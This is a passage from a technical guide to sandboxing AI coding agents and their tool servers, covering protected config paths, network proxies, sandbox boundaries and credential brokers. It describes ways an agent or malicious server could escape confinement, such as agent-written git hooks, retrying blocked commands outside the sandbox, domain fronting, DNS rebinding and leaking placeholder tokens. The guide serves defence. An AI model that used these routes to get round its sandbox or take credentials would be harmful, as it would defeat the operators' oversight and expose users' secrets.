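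The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file-editing tools follow its permission modes, which determine when Claude Code asks the user for approval. An older edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* said that Claude Code automatically approved writes to protected paths only when bypass mode was active or available during planning. The current edition gives a rule for each mode. In bypass mode, Claude Code writes to `.git` and `.claude` without asking, which is why Anthropic recommends that mode only in isolated environments.

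Stdio tool servers run outside the shell sandbox too, so these protected paths don't stop a malicious server from editing `~/.claude.json` directly. To prevent this, the operator has to isolate the server or the whole client.

### The gap on Linux

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, can run Claude Code and its tool servers in one sandbox. It always blocks writes to `.mcp.json`, Git hooks, shell startup files and a few other paths at the top of the project. macOS checks these rules at each write, so there they also cover files and repositories that appear later.

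On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked paths once, at launch. According to Anthropic, the runtime reliably covers the top level of the project and makes a shallow search of subfolders for matching paths, but it doesn't cover anything created later in the session. If the agent clones a second repository during the session, it can write that repository's hooks, which are programs that Git runs at certain points, such as before a commit. If the user later commits in the new repository from an ordinary terminal, a pre-commit hook written by the agent runs outside the sandbox.

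Anthropic tells operators that after an unattended run on Linux, they should review whatever the session created. This is feasible for a small project, but an agent may create thousands of files. For an evaluation worker, it is better to keep only the output the test needs and discard the rest of the working folder.

The runtime has another weakness on every system, because Claude Code needs write access to `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json`. A session that can change the configuration there can add a hook or tool server that runs without the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic recommends denying writes to individual configuration paths, and a denial takes precedence over a broader grant. This works for `settings.json` but less well for `~/.claude.json`, where Claude Code keeps server entries alongside account details and records that it updates itself.

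A temporary configuration directory avoids the conflict. The operator creates it first because, on Linux, the runtime applies write grants only to paths that already exist. The operator then gives the session access to this directory instead of the real one. The session can change anything there, but the next session won't read those changes.

### Settings that a repository can't supply

A repository's settings file may come from a stranger, so Claude Code ignores some values in it. The file can't disable filesystem isolation or let sandboxed commands control other Mac applications. It also can't start a session in bypass mode or in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic says the file could turn on bypass mode before version 2.1.257.

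By default, though, a repository can still loosen the sandbox in other ways. For example, it can list commands that should run outside it. The operator can prevent this by passing the following through `--settings` or putting it in managed settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last value stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Since version 2.1.285, it also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen the sandbox, according to Anthropic. A repository can still add restrictions. The same value in the user's own file stops the retries but leaves the repository's other sandbox settings in force. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if it can't start the sandbox, instead of running commands without one.

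### NVIDIA's stricter rule

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking every agent write to an agent's configuration files, including files inside the project. Under this guidance, only the user should edit these files, by hand, and the application shouldn't offer a way to approve an agent's change. NVIDIA's reasons are that hooks and local tool servers often run outside the sandbox and that prompts lead to approval fatigue.

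Claude Code is more permissive because a user can approve a retry outside the sandbox, and the file tools can make an edit if the permission mode allows it. NVIDIA also counts instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` as configuration, while Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include them.

NVIDIA bases its advice on its security team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks the rule would stop or how much work it would interrupt. For an evaluation worker, the strict rule is right because nobody is present to judge a request and few tasks need the agent to change its own settings. On a developer's machine, a complete ban is harder to justify for instruction files, which people reasonably ask agents to draft. The ban makes more sense for files that can start a program, because they change rarely and one mistaken approval can give an attacker the user's full access.

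### What the protection costs

Protected files can make ordinary Git commands fail. If an agent switches to a branch with a different version of `.claude/skills`, Git tries to replace files that the sandbox blocks it from changing. Git then stops with the message "unable to unlink old", followed on Linux by "Read-only file system". Anthropic suggests approving a retry outside the sandbox or running the command in another terminal. The user should review the changed files before doing either, because the branch may contain a hook or server they haven't seen.

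A project can also use one of the protected names by accident. Sandboxed commands can't write a file called `config` at the top of the working folder. On Linux, the sandbox deletes a top-level folder called `objects` or `refs` if it appears while a command is running, so a build loses any output it puts there. Using another folder name avoids the problem.

The Linux sandbox protects a settings file that doesn't exist yet by putting an empty, read-only file in its place while a command runs. If something kills the session before it cleans up, the empty file stays there and prevents Claude Code from saving settings later. A worker that kills tasks when they run out of time can easily cause this. `claude doctor` lists the leftover files, and the operator can delete them once no session is running in that project.

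### Cleaning up after an unwanted change

If a server or agent may have changed a user's settings, deleting the suspicious entry isn't enough:

1. Close every session of the client, including background sessions, and stop the tool servers they started. A running session can keep an environment variable after its line has gone from the file.
2. Copy the transcripts and the changed files, because they may show what happened. `claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts, so it should wait.
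3. Compare the client's settings, the project files, the shell startup files and Git's configuration with a trusted copy. Other agent applications on the machine have their own files to check.
4. Remove the unwanted entries, along with any permissions or trust decisions that the user didn't make.
5. Replace every credential that the added program could have read.

Claude Code backs up `~/.claude.json` before writing to it, but keeps only the five most recent copies. On a busy machine, all five may already contain the unwanted entry, so a separate backup is more dependable. Claude Code can also run a hook whenever it detects a change to a settings file, which an operator could use to log the time of each change. If the run used a temporary configuration directory and nothing wrote outside it, the operator can delete that directory instead of following steps 3 and 4, but still needs to replace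 the credentials.

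## Confining the server's files, processes and network connections

A temporary configuration directory protects the user's settings from accidental changes, but the issue-tracker server can still open any file and contact any machine that the worker can. A sandbox can block this access, but only for the processes it covers, and many agent applications run tool servers outside it.

### Which processes the sandbox covers

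According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's shell sandbox does not cover local tool servers, file tools, hooks or small helpers such as the command that fills the status line. If an operator blocks a file only in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't read it, but Claude's Read tool still can.

In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of local sandboxes for Copilot that confined only the shell commands Copilot started. By November, GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* listed a "Sandbox MCP servers" option for Copilot CLI, the terminal version. The option is on by default, but it takes effect only once the user enables the sandbox.

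VS Code can confine stdio servers individually. According to its *MCP configuration reference*, setting `sandboxEnabled` to true in a server's entry gives that server its own lists of writable folders and allowed domains. The setting works only on macOS and Linux, and only in VS Code's own configuration format, not in the portable `.mcp.json` file that a team might use to share its servers.

VS Code also approves a sandboxed server's tool calls automatically, "because the server runs in a controlled environment". The sandbox can stop the server from reading an SSH key, but the agent can still close 500 issues on a tracker that the server is supposed to contact. Turning on the sandbox therefore removes the approval prompt that might have caught such a call.

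Codex's sandbox covers the commands Codex starts and its built-in file operations, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Vaughan's *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata* (2026) explains that since version 0.125.0 Codex can also send a tool server the current sandbox policy along with a tool call. This does not confine the server. A database server can use the policy to offer only read operations in a read-only session, but a malicious server can ignore it. Operators should assume that Codex's local servers are unconfined.

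Zed, another code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal and fetch tools but not tool servers or the tool that edits files. When the agent software OpenClaw runs Codex with sandboxing active, it normally disables the user's tool servers, because they would run on the host outside the sandbox.

| Product | Local tool servers | How to confine one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Outside the sandbox | Wrap the server or the whole client |
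| Codex | Assume they are outside | Wrap the server or the whole client |
| Copilot CLI | Inside once the sandbox is on | Leave "Sandbox MCP servers" on |
| VS Code | Outside by default | Set `sandboxEnabled` in the server's entry |
| Zed | Outside the sandbox | Wrap the server |

### Wrapping the server or the client

Wrapping a server means starting it through a program that sets up a sandbox first. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, whose command is `srt`, can do this for any stdio server:

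```json
"issue-tracker": {
  "command": "/usr/local/bin/srt",
  "args": [
    "--settings", "/opt/tool-servers/tracker/sandbox.json",
    "/opt/tool-servers/tracker/bin/tracker-server"
  ]
}
```

The file `sandbox.json` holds the limits. This version assumes that home directories are under `/home`:

```json
{
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": ["tracker.example.com"],
    "deniedDomains": []
  },
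  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["/home"],
    "allowWrite": [],
    "denyWrite": []
  }
}
```

The server can now contact only one host, can't read anyone's home directory, and can write only to a few paths that the runtime always permits. gradion-ai, whose software runs Python code for agents, suggests the same method in its documentation because its code sandbox doesn't affect tool servers either. Its example also stops the confined process from reading or changing the sandbox's settings file.

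It is best to name the settings file explicitly with `--settings`, because Anthropic says the runtime then refuses to start if the file is missing or invalid. Without that option or a default settings file, the runtime still starts, with the network blocked and few writable paths, so a clean start doesn't prove that it loaded the operator's settings. The runtime is in beta and its configuration format may change, so operators should pin its version. They should also install it somewhere the sandboxed process can't write.

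Running `srt claude` puts the whole client inside the sandbox, along with its file tools, hooks and tool servers, but they all share one policy. Claude Code needs to write to the project and to `~/.claude`, and to reach Anthropic's API, so the tracker server gets the same access. On Linux, the server could also read the client's saved login. Wrapping the client protects the rest of the machine from the server. Wrapping the server also protects the client and its files, but if an operator wraps only the server, the agent's file tools stay unconfined.

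An evaluation worker needs both kinds of protection. The operator can put the client in a container or virtual machine and give each third-party server its own narrower sandbox. Docker Sandboxes, which is free, can provide the outer layer by running Claude Code in a small virtual machine with its own copy of the Docker service.

### How the boundaries work

On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot all use bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program inside new namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of one part of the system. A typical launch goes like this:

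1. Bubblewrap builds a file tree from the folders its caller lists, each either read-only or writable. The program can't see any others.
2. It creates a process namespace with a fresh `/proc`, so the program can't use `/proc` to read the client's environment.
3. It creates a network namespace with no connection to the real network.
4. It starts the program, and any child processes stay inside the same namespaces.

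A seccomp filter can also block particular system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp together by default.

macOS has no equivalent of these namespaces. Its Seatbelt framework leaves the file tree as it is and checks each operation against a list of rules. A sandboxed program might see that a file exists but get an error when it opens it. Seatbelt applies its rules to network connections in the same way.

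Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, also checks access. A process uses it to give up rights it won't need, and neither the process nor its children can get them back. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, an unofficial description of Codex's source code, describes Codex using Landlock as a backup when bubblewrap is unavailable. The backup makes the whole file tree readable but only the project and a few other paths writable.

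A container also uses namespaces, but its files come from a prepared image plus any folders the operator mounts into it. Under all of these methods, the process shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape.

gVisor reduces that risk by placing another program between the container and the kernel. This program handles most system calls itself, so malicious code would have to exploit gVisor first and would then still have only limited access to the real kernel. A microVM, which is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, runs its own kernel. Anthropic points out that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the software that simulates the hardware.

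| Boundary | Kernel | Files | Network | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | Host's | Only the listed folders | None, or the host's | Small, no image needed |
| Seatbelt | Host's | The Mac's, with access checks | The Mac's, with access checks | Small, no image needed |
| Landlock | Host's | The machine's, with access checks | The machine's, though newer kernels can limit TCP ports | Small, no image needed |
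| Container | Host's | An image and mounted folders | Its own, or none | Larger, needs an image |
| gVisor | Mostly gVisor's own layer | An image and mounted folders | Its own, or none | A container's, plus slower system calls |
| MicroVM | Its own | A disk image and shared folders | Its own, or none | Has to boot a kernel |

Boot time alone is a weak reason to avoid a microVM. According to Anthropic, the microVM software Firecracker can boot in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. On Corelight's workstation, a client started one server 162 times in a week. Booting a microVM each time would have added about 20 seconds that week, not counting the time to start Node.js or the server itself.

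NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel where possible, and a separate user account for the sandboxed processes. An evaluation worker that runs code from strangers needs its own kernel, especially if it shares a machine with other customers' work, but an issue-tracker server whose code has been reviewed and frozen probably doesn't.

### Why readable files still matter

By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write to only a few folders but can read almost the whole computer, including `~/.aws/credentials` and private SSH keys. Anthropic says there is no built-in list of credential files to block, so the operator has to write one.

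Blocking the whole home directory and then allowing the project is safer than listing individual secrets, because nobody has to remember every file. When two of Claude Code's read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies. In a project's settings file, the path `.` means the project, but in the user's settings file it means `~/.claude`, so an operator who copies the rules from one file to the other can accidentally block the project. The `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting avoids this problem by blocking home directories and other user files without path rules.

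Copilot starts with narrower access. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* says that sandboxed tools can read the project and selected system and developer-tool locations, but not the entire home directory. Those locations can still contain secrets. The "Allow dev tool access" option, on by default, lets sandboxed commands read package manager settings, including any registry tokens stored there.

NVIDIA calls limits on network access and file writes mandatory but only recommends limits on file reads. This makes sense for a coding agent, which often needs to read libraries and tools across the machine. A tool server usually needs to read fewer files. The issue-tracker server needs only its own program files, the system's libraries and its certificates, so blocking access to other files causes little disruption.

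File limits and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a process with open network access can send out any secret it can read. A process that can write anywhere can gain network access by changing a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

Exposing the Docker socket to a sandbox can undo both limits. It is a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to communicate, and Docker's command-line tool sends requests through it to the Docker service. That service runs outside the sandbox, normally with administrator rights, and can start containers with access to any of the host's files. If an operator mounts `/var/run/docker.sock` into a sandbox, the process inside can use the service to do what the sandbox forbids.

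The host's Docker socket must therefore stay outside the container. If the agent has to build or run containers, a microVM with its own Docker service is a better choice, because the agent's requests then affect only that virtual machine. A client that launches each tool server with `docker run` also needs access to Docker, so it can't safely run inside a container that uses the host's socket.

Other Unix sockets can cause similar problems. On Linux, Claude Code blocks them only if its optional seccomp filter is installed. Without the filter, a sandboxed command in WSL2, the Linux environment in Windows, can use such a socket to start a Windows program outside the sandbox.

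### How a connection leaves the sandbox

Suppose a program in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux requests `https://tracker.example.com`:

1. The program has no direct route to the network. It reads the proxy variables and connects to a relay inside the sandbox.
2. The relay passes the connection through a Unix socket to the outbound proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the name `tracker.example.com` with the denied and allowed domains.
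4. The proxy looks up the name and checks the address it gets back.
5. The proxy connects to the tracker and copies the encrypted data in both directions.

Because the proxy is outside the sandbox, the program can't change the proxy's rules or stop it.

Step 3 gives less protection in unattended runs that use bypass mode. Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, and a request for a new host normally causes a prompt, but in bypass mode the proxy allows connections to unlisted hosts without a prompt. The operator can prevent this by setting `strictAllowlist` to true in the user's settings, in managed settings or through `--settings`. An entry without a port allows every port on that host, so `tracker.example.com:443` is better for a tracker that uses only HTTPS.

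Other products have different defaults, and a sandbox that is on may not filter the network. Codex starts with network access off, but turning it on without also enabling the `network_proxy` feature gives commands unrestricted access. Copilot CLI allows outbound connections by default, and adding the first "Allow" rule blocks most other hosts. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that turning on VS Code's sandbox doesn't block outbound connections.

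### Checking the address behind a name

A hostname check approves only a name, and the name's owner can point it to any address. The proxy runs on the host, so it can reach services that the sandboxed program can't. One is the cloud metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which gives programs on a cloud machine information about that machine and often temporary credentials. Others listen on loopback addresses such as 127.0.0.1 and may not require a login because only local programs should be able to reach them.

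Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, including loopback addresses, the metadata address and the machine's own addresses. A developer whose test site uses a name such as `myapp.test` has to allow its IP address, preferably with a port. Anthropic describes this check for Claude Code's proxy, so an operator who wraps a server with the standalone runtime should test whether the installed version has it too.

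Products also treat private networks differently. If the tracker has an internal address such as 10.1.2.3, Claude Code's proxy connects once someone allows the hostname. OpenAI says that Codex's proxy blocks hostnames with private addresses, even if they match an allowed domain, unless the operator adds a local exception. Codex's rule is safer for a worker that needs only public sites, but Claude Code's is easier to use on a company network. GitHub's Copilot CLI has the strictest rule for hostnames with several addresses, because its proxy blocks the request if any of those addresses is denied.

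The answer to a lookup can also change between the check and the connection. This is called DNS rebinding, after the system that translates names into addresses. The proxy can guard against it by connecting to the address it checked, without looking up the name again. OpenAI acknowledges that its check is "best-effort" and doesn't always do this. It advises operators who expect hostile name servers to add a network-level control, such as a firewall that blocks the metadata address and internal ranges for the whole sandbox.

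### What a hostname filter can't see

After step 5, the proxy relays data encrypted with TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, without decrypting it. The proxy can therefore detect that the server contacted the tracker, but not whether the server read an issue or posted a stolen file in one.

Broad domains make this worse. If the operator allows `github.com` so that a server can read one repository, the server can also send data to any repository there that accepts it. An attacker can simply open an account on the site instead of using a suspicious-looking domain. Data can even leak through the tracker's own domain if outsiders can read its issues. Separate hostnames for separate services limit the damage, but many services put all their customers on one hostname.

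A sandboxed program may also get around the proxy's list of allowed domains through domain fronting, which is possible because large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines. The program gives the proxy an allowed name but names a different site inside the encrypted request, and some networks will deliver the request to that site. A proxy can catch this only if it decrypts the request and compares the two names.

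Such a proxy needs the same certificate setup as a company proxy that inspects traffic. Even then, some programs will fail because they accept only a particular certificate from their service. Claude Code's experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting decrypts traffic so that the proxy can substitute credentials, but Anthropic says the setting doesn't filter content. An operator who wants rules such as "read issues but don't create them" needs a custom proxy.

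For the issue-tracker server, a filter that allows one exact host is probably enough if the server's token is also limited to the right project. Decrypting TLS traffic is easier to justify when a server needs access to a large shared site or handles data that would cause serious harm if it leaked.

### What the prompt figure measures

With sandboxing, users also have fewer commands to approve. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic did not report how many users this covered, for how long or for which tasks, and its engineers may not be typical users.

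The figure also doesn't measure security. Anthropic didn't report how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how often it broke a command. Fewer prompts could help people read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic didn't measure that. Because the figure comes from a sandbox for shell commands, it isn't evidence of how well the same limits work for tool servers. The stronger argument for sandboxing is that the operating system enforces the limits on child processes as well, even when an approved command does something unexpected.

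The remaining prompts matter because many are requests to allow a new host or leave the sandbox. In Claude Code, a host that the user approves once stays allowed for the rest of the session. NVIDIA considers this kind of approval inadequate and recommends asking every time. That would be safer but would bring back the approval fatigue that sandboxing is meant to reduce. Writing a short list of allowed hosts in advance avoids most of this conflict.

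### Programs that don't work in a sandbox

Developers often object that sandboxes break ordinary tools. According to Anthropic's own troubleshooting guide, Docker commands fail, as do database drivers and plain `ssh` connections that ignore the proxy variables. Git over SSH works on Linux once someone allows the host.

Claude Code's usual fix is `excludedCommands`, a list of commands that run outside the sandbox. These commands get the user's full file and network access, which is often much more than they need.

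| What fails | Exception | What the exception reopens | Narrower option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database script | Exclude the script | All files and hosts, and the agent may be able to edit the script first | A container with a firewall rule for the database |
| Docker Compose | Exclude `docker compose *` | Anything the project's Compose file requests, and the agent may be able to edit that file | A microVM with its own Docker service |
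| Git over SSH on macOS | Exclude Git's network commands | All files and hosts for those commands | HTTPS with a limited token |
| A local test server on macOS | Set `allowLocalBinding` | Every service listening on the Mac's localhost | An excluded script that the user approves each time |
| GitHub's `gh` tool on macOS | Exclude `gh *` | Full access, including the tool's saved login | Run it in a Linux container |

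The first narrower option works because a firewall can filter connections by address and port, so the database driver doesn't need to support a proxy. The operator has to update the rule if the database's address changes. Anthropic also suggests a transparent proxy, which receives redirected connections without requiring proxy support in the program. Both options take more work than excluding a command, but they keep the file limits in place.

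A command runs outside the sandbox only if an exclusion pattern matches the text of the whole command line. A script that calls Docker internally stays sandboxed, and so does a line that combines `docker compose build` with a command that isn't on the list. This prevents some accidents, but it doesn't help if the pattern covers a project script that the agent can rewrite, so Anthropic suggests asking the user to approve each run of such a script.

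A permission rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. For example, if a user allows `curl *` to avoid repeated prompts and `curl` fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside under the same rule. The user can require a prompt for every retry outside the sandbox, or turn these retries off as described for `allowUnsandboxedCommands`.

Copilot has a similar bypass, which the user normally has to approve. GitHub warns that a command run this way skips the proxy and receives its ordinary environment, including any real secrets. A sensible response to any blocked command, as VS Code advises, is to find out which path or host it needs and add only that.

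The objection is weaker for tool servers than for an agent's shell. Nobody can predict every command that a coding agent will run, but the issue-tracker server connects to one destination and uses a fixed set of files, so the operator can work out its limits once and test them. A database tool server is harder to fit behind an HTTP proxy, so a separate container suits it well.

Zed warns that a sandboxed agent can leave a changed build file in the project, which the user may later run from an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox. Building the project inside the sandbox protects against this, as does reviewing build files before using them. Zed also suggests turning off language servers that run code from the project. A tool server that doesn't need to write to the project shouldn't have permission to do so.

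### Sandboxes that start without protection

Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap or the relay program `socat` is missing, unless the operator has set `failIfUnavailable`. It does the same on native Windows, which its sandbox doesn't support. A worker built from a slightly different machine image could run a batch of tests unsandboxed while every command appeared to work normally.

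A dependency can also be installed but unable to run. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic recommends a policy exception for bubblewrap alone, while OpenAI gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's fix is better on a shared worker because it keeps the restriction in place for other programs.

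If Codex can't find bubblewrap at startup, it shows a warning and tries its own bundled helper program. On an unattended worker, the warning will go unnoticed unless the launch script checks for it. Codex also uses the first `bwrap` on PATH, which is another reason to give the client a fixed PATH. According to OpenOxide, the Landlock backup silently continues with reduced isolation on Linux kernels older than 5.13.

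Copilot's behaviour is safer here. GitHub says that if the system can't enforce a requested policy, the command fails with an error instead of running unprotected. Every product should do this for unattended work, because a failure is easier to notice than a missing sandbox.

An unprivileged container may prevent bubblewrap from mounting a fresh `/proc`. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting uses the container's existing `/proc` instead, which exposes information about other processes in the container. Anthropic recommends the setting only when the container already provides enough isolation. OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox inside such a container, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. In either setup, the tracker server should run in a separate container from the client.

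Testing the sandbox boundary is safer than trusting a status message, but the test has to run the same way as the real program. In Claude Code, for example, a command that the user types at the `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it can't show whether the agent's commands are sandboxed.

For the issue-tracker server, the worker can start a small test program through the same `srt` entry. The program should be able to contact the tracker, but not to read a dummy secret in the home directory, connect directly to an outside address, reach an unlisted host through the proxy, or reach the metadata address. If any result is wrong, the worker should stop before starting the real server or giving it a token.

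## Keeping real credentials away from the server

The sandbox now lets the issue-tracker server contact only the tracker, but TRACKER_TOKEN is still stored in plain text in the server's environment. If the token ends up in a log, or in an issue that outsiders can read, a stranger can use it from another computer even after the worker has shut down.

Strangers search for such copies. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy keys, including AWS and OpenAI keys, in 300 container images on public registries, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round, the median time from publishing an image to the first use of its AWS key was 51 seconds. Bots also tested the OpenAI keys soon after each upload, but didn't use them again for weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received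 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied the account.

Keys in public images are easier to find than a token on a private worker, so these times don't apply directly to the token, but they suggest that an operator can't count on revoking a leaked key before somebody uses it.

### Four arrangements

An operator can avoid giving a server the real secret by using a credential broker, a component outside the sandbox that holds the secret and adds it to approved requests. The sandboxed process gets a placeholder credential that is useless on its own, and the broker replaces it with the real one.

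| Arrangement | Who can read the secret | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The server gets the secret | The server, its child processes and anyone who obtains a copy | All of them, from anywhere, until someone revokes it |
| The operator withholds the secret | Nobody in the sandbox | Nobody in the sandbox |
| The server gets a placeholder | The broker and the service that receives the secret | The server, through the broker, at approved hosts |
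| A remote tool server holds the secret | The remote server and the service behind it | The remote server, and its clients through the tools it offers |

Withholding is the best choice for any secret a server doesn't need, such as the worker's GITHUB_TOKEN. In Claude Code's sandbox settings, `deny` mode removes a listed variable from sandboxed commands or stops them from reading a listed file. Any settings file can add a `deny` entry, and no other file can cancel it.

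The issue-tracker server can't log in without its token, so the operator has to choose the first, third or fourth arrangement. The first needs no extra software. The third often works without changes to the server, because the server treats the placeholder as an ordinary token. The fourth needs a second server, but nothing has to decrypt the agent's traffic. Anthropic's example is a Git tool server that passes the agent's commands to a proxy on the host, and the proxy logs in to the repository.

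### A masked token in Claude Code

Claude Code can act as a broker for sandboxed shell commands. Suppose the agent runs a script that calls the tracker's API. The operator lists TRACKER_TOKEN with the mode `mask`, names `tracker.example.com` under `injectHosts`, and turns on the experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting. A request then goes like this:

1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session, which Anthropic calls the sentinel, and gives it to the script as the value of TRACKER_TOKEN.
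2. The script puts the placeholder in its login header and connects to the sandbox's proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the tracker is among the allowed domains.
4. The proxy sets up the encrypted connection with the script itself, using its own certificate, so it can read the request.
5. The proxy finds the placeholder and compares the destination with `injectHosts`.
6. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to the tracker over a second encrypted connection.

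The script never holds the real token, so it can't write the token to a log or include it in a crash report.

Claude Code accepts `mask` entries only from the user's settings, managed settings and the `--settings` option. A repository's own settings file can't add one, because each entry lets the proxy send a real credential somewhere. If any settings file lists the same variable under `deny`, the script doesn't even get the placeholder.

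By default, the placeholder replaces the variable's whole value. This can break a program that reads a database address from DATABASE_URL, because the address contains a host and database name as well as the password. The operator can supply a pattern that marks the secret part, so that Claude Code masks only that part.

### Which hosts get the real token

The `injectHosts` list is optional. If the operator leaves it out, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every host in `allowedDomains`. If those domains were the tracker, the npm registry and a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account, requests to all three would contain the real token.

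| Where the script sends the placeholder | With `injectHosts` set to the tracker | Without `injectHosts` |
|---|---|---|
| `tracker.example.com` | The tracker gets the real token | The tracker gets the real token |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | The registry gets the placeholder | The registry gets the real token |
| `files.example.net` | The site gets the placeholder | The site gets the real token |
| A host that isn't allowed | The proxy refuses the connection | The proxy refuses the connection |

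The third row shows the most dangerous case. A malicious script sends the placeholder to the attacker's account at `files.example.net`. The placeholder is worthless by itself, but without `injectHosts` the proxy replaces it with the real token on the way. The operator allowed that site for sharing files and may never have considered that a tracker token could be sent there.

Docker changed the equivalent default in Docker Sandboxes. Docker says that since version 0.51.0, released on 3 November 2026, a custom secret with no destination host no longer works. The new default is better because an operator who forgets to specify a host gets a failed login instead of a leaked token.

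Claude Code ignores port numbers when it compares a destination with `injectHosts`. If another service runs on a different port of the tracker's machine, the operator can keep the token from reaching it by allowing connections only to `tracker.example.com:443`.

A broker can leak the real token if it replaces placeholders everywhere in a request, including in the text of a new issue. An agent could post its placeholder in an issue, the tracker would store the real token, and the agent could read it back. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a narrower rule for custom secrets, under which the proxy replaces a placeholder only in the request headers chosen for that secret. Operators of other brokers can test for this leak by posting the placeholder for a worthless token in a test issue.

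A service may also repeat the token in its reply, for instance in an error message that includes the request's headers. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it searches the reply for that secret and masks it, including in common encodings such as base64. Docker warns that the filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous two-way communication, and that it can miss a secret that a service splits across several fields.

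### Why AWS requests need a new signature

Replacing text works for a token that the program sends with each request. An AWS secret key works differently, because the program never sends it. The program uses the key to compute a signature, and AWS, which also knows the key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. In outline, AWS's usual method, SigV4, works like this:

```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
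k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, summary of the request)
```

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new message. The signed summary covers the request's time, address, content and main headers, so changing any of these invalidates the signature.

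A program uses its AWS secret key to sign requests but doesn't send the key itself. If a sandboxed program holds a placeholder for the secret, it computes the signature from the placeholder. The request contains no copy of the secret for the proxy to replace, so the proxy has to sign the whole request again with the real key. It recognises these requests by the placeholder for the access key ID, which the program does send. The operator has to mask both `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, because if the operator masks only the secret, the proxy doesn't recognise the request and AWS rejects it.

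According to Anthropic, the proxy can't recompute the signatures on streaming uploads or presigned URLs, which are web addresses that carry their own signature. When a program signs one of these with a masked key, the proxy stops the request. A tool that depends on them needs an alternative, such as a remote server that does the upload.

### Mistakes that expose the real value

If the operator masks a variable in Claude Code but leaves TLS termination off, the proxy can't see inside the encrypted request to replace the placeholder with the real credential. The placeholder reaches the tracker unchanged and the login fails, but nothing leaks. The `claude doctor` command warns about this mistake.

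A mistake in masking a file can expose the secret in it. GitHub's command-line tool keeps its token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` alongside other settings, so the operator might write a pattern that matches only the token. If the pattern matches nothing, perhaps because a new version of the tool writes the file differently, Claude Code by default skips the entry, and sandboxed commands can read the real file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent. When the file may contain a secret, the operator should set `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny`, which blocks the file.

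This problem mainly affects Linux. On macOS, Claude Code doesn't create a masked copy of a file and normally blocks the whole file. This is safer, but tools that need the file to log in stop working in the sandbox. On either system, an operator can check the result by asking Claude to print the file from a sandboxed command.

### A broker for the issue-tracker server

None of this protects the issue-tracker server's token if Claude Code starts the server in the usual way, outside the shell sandbox. The server then gets the real TRACKER_TOKEN, even if the operator has masked that variable for the agent's shell.

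Docker Sandboxes puts the broker around the whole microVM. If the client runs inside, so do the stdio servers it starts. The operator could register the tracker's token on the host like this:

```
sbx secret set-custom \
    --sandbox tracker-task \
    --host tracker.example.com \
    --env TRACKER_TOKEN \
    --header Authorization
```

The command prompts for the real token, stores it on the host and generates a placeholder for use inside the sandbox. If the sandbox already exists, the operator also has to set TRACKER_TOKEN to the placeholder inside it. The client passes the placeholder to the server, and Docker's proxy replaces it with the real token in requests to the tracker. Docker still calls custom secrets experimental, so an operator should test this setup after every update.

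In a check published by DZone, a user searched the environment of a Docker sandbox for words such as "token", "secret" and "password" and found nothing, although the agent inside had just made dozens of successful API calls. This is a single test, but the result fits Docker's description.

A broker can also avoid decrypting traffic. If the tracker server lets the operator choose the tracker's address, the operator can enter the broker's address instead. The server then sends its requests to the broker, which adds the token and forwards them to the tracker over an encrypted connection. NVIDIA (2026) describes how its OpenShell software uses this method for model requests. The agent calls a local address, and a router removes any credential the agent supplied and inserts the real key. With this method, the server doesn't need to trust a new certificate, but each service needs its own setup.

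### How a changed kit could redirect Docker's secrets

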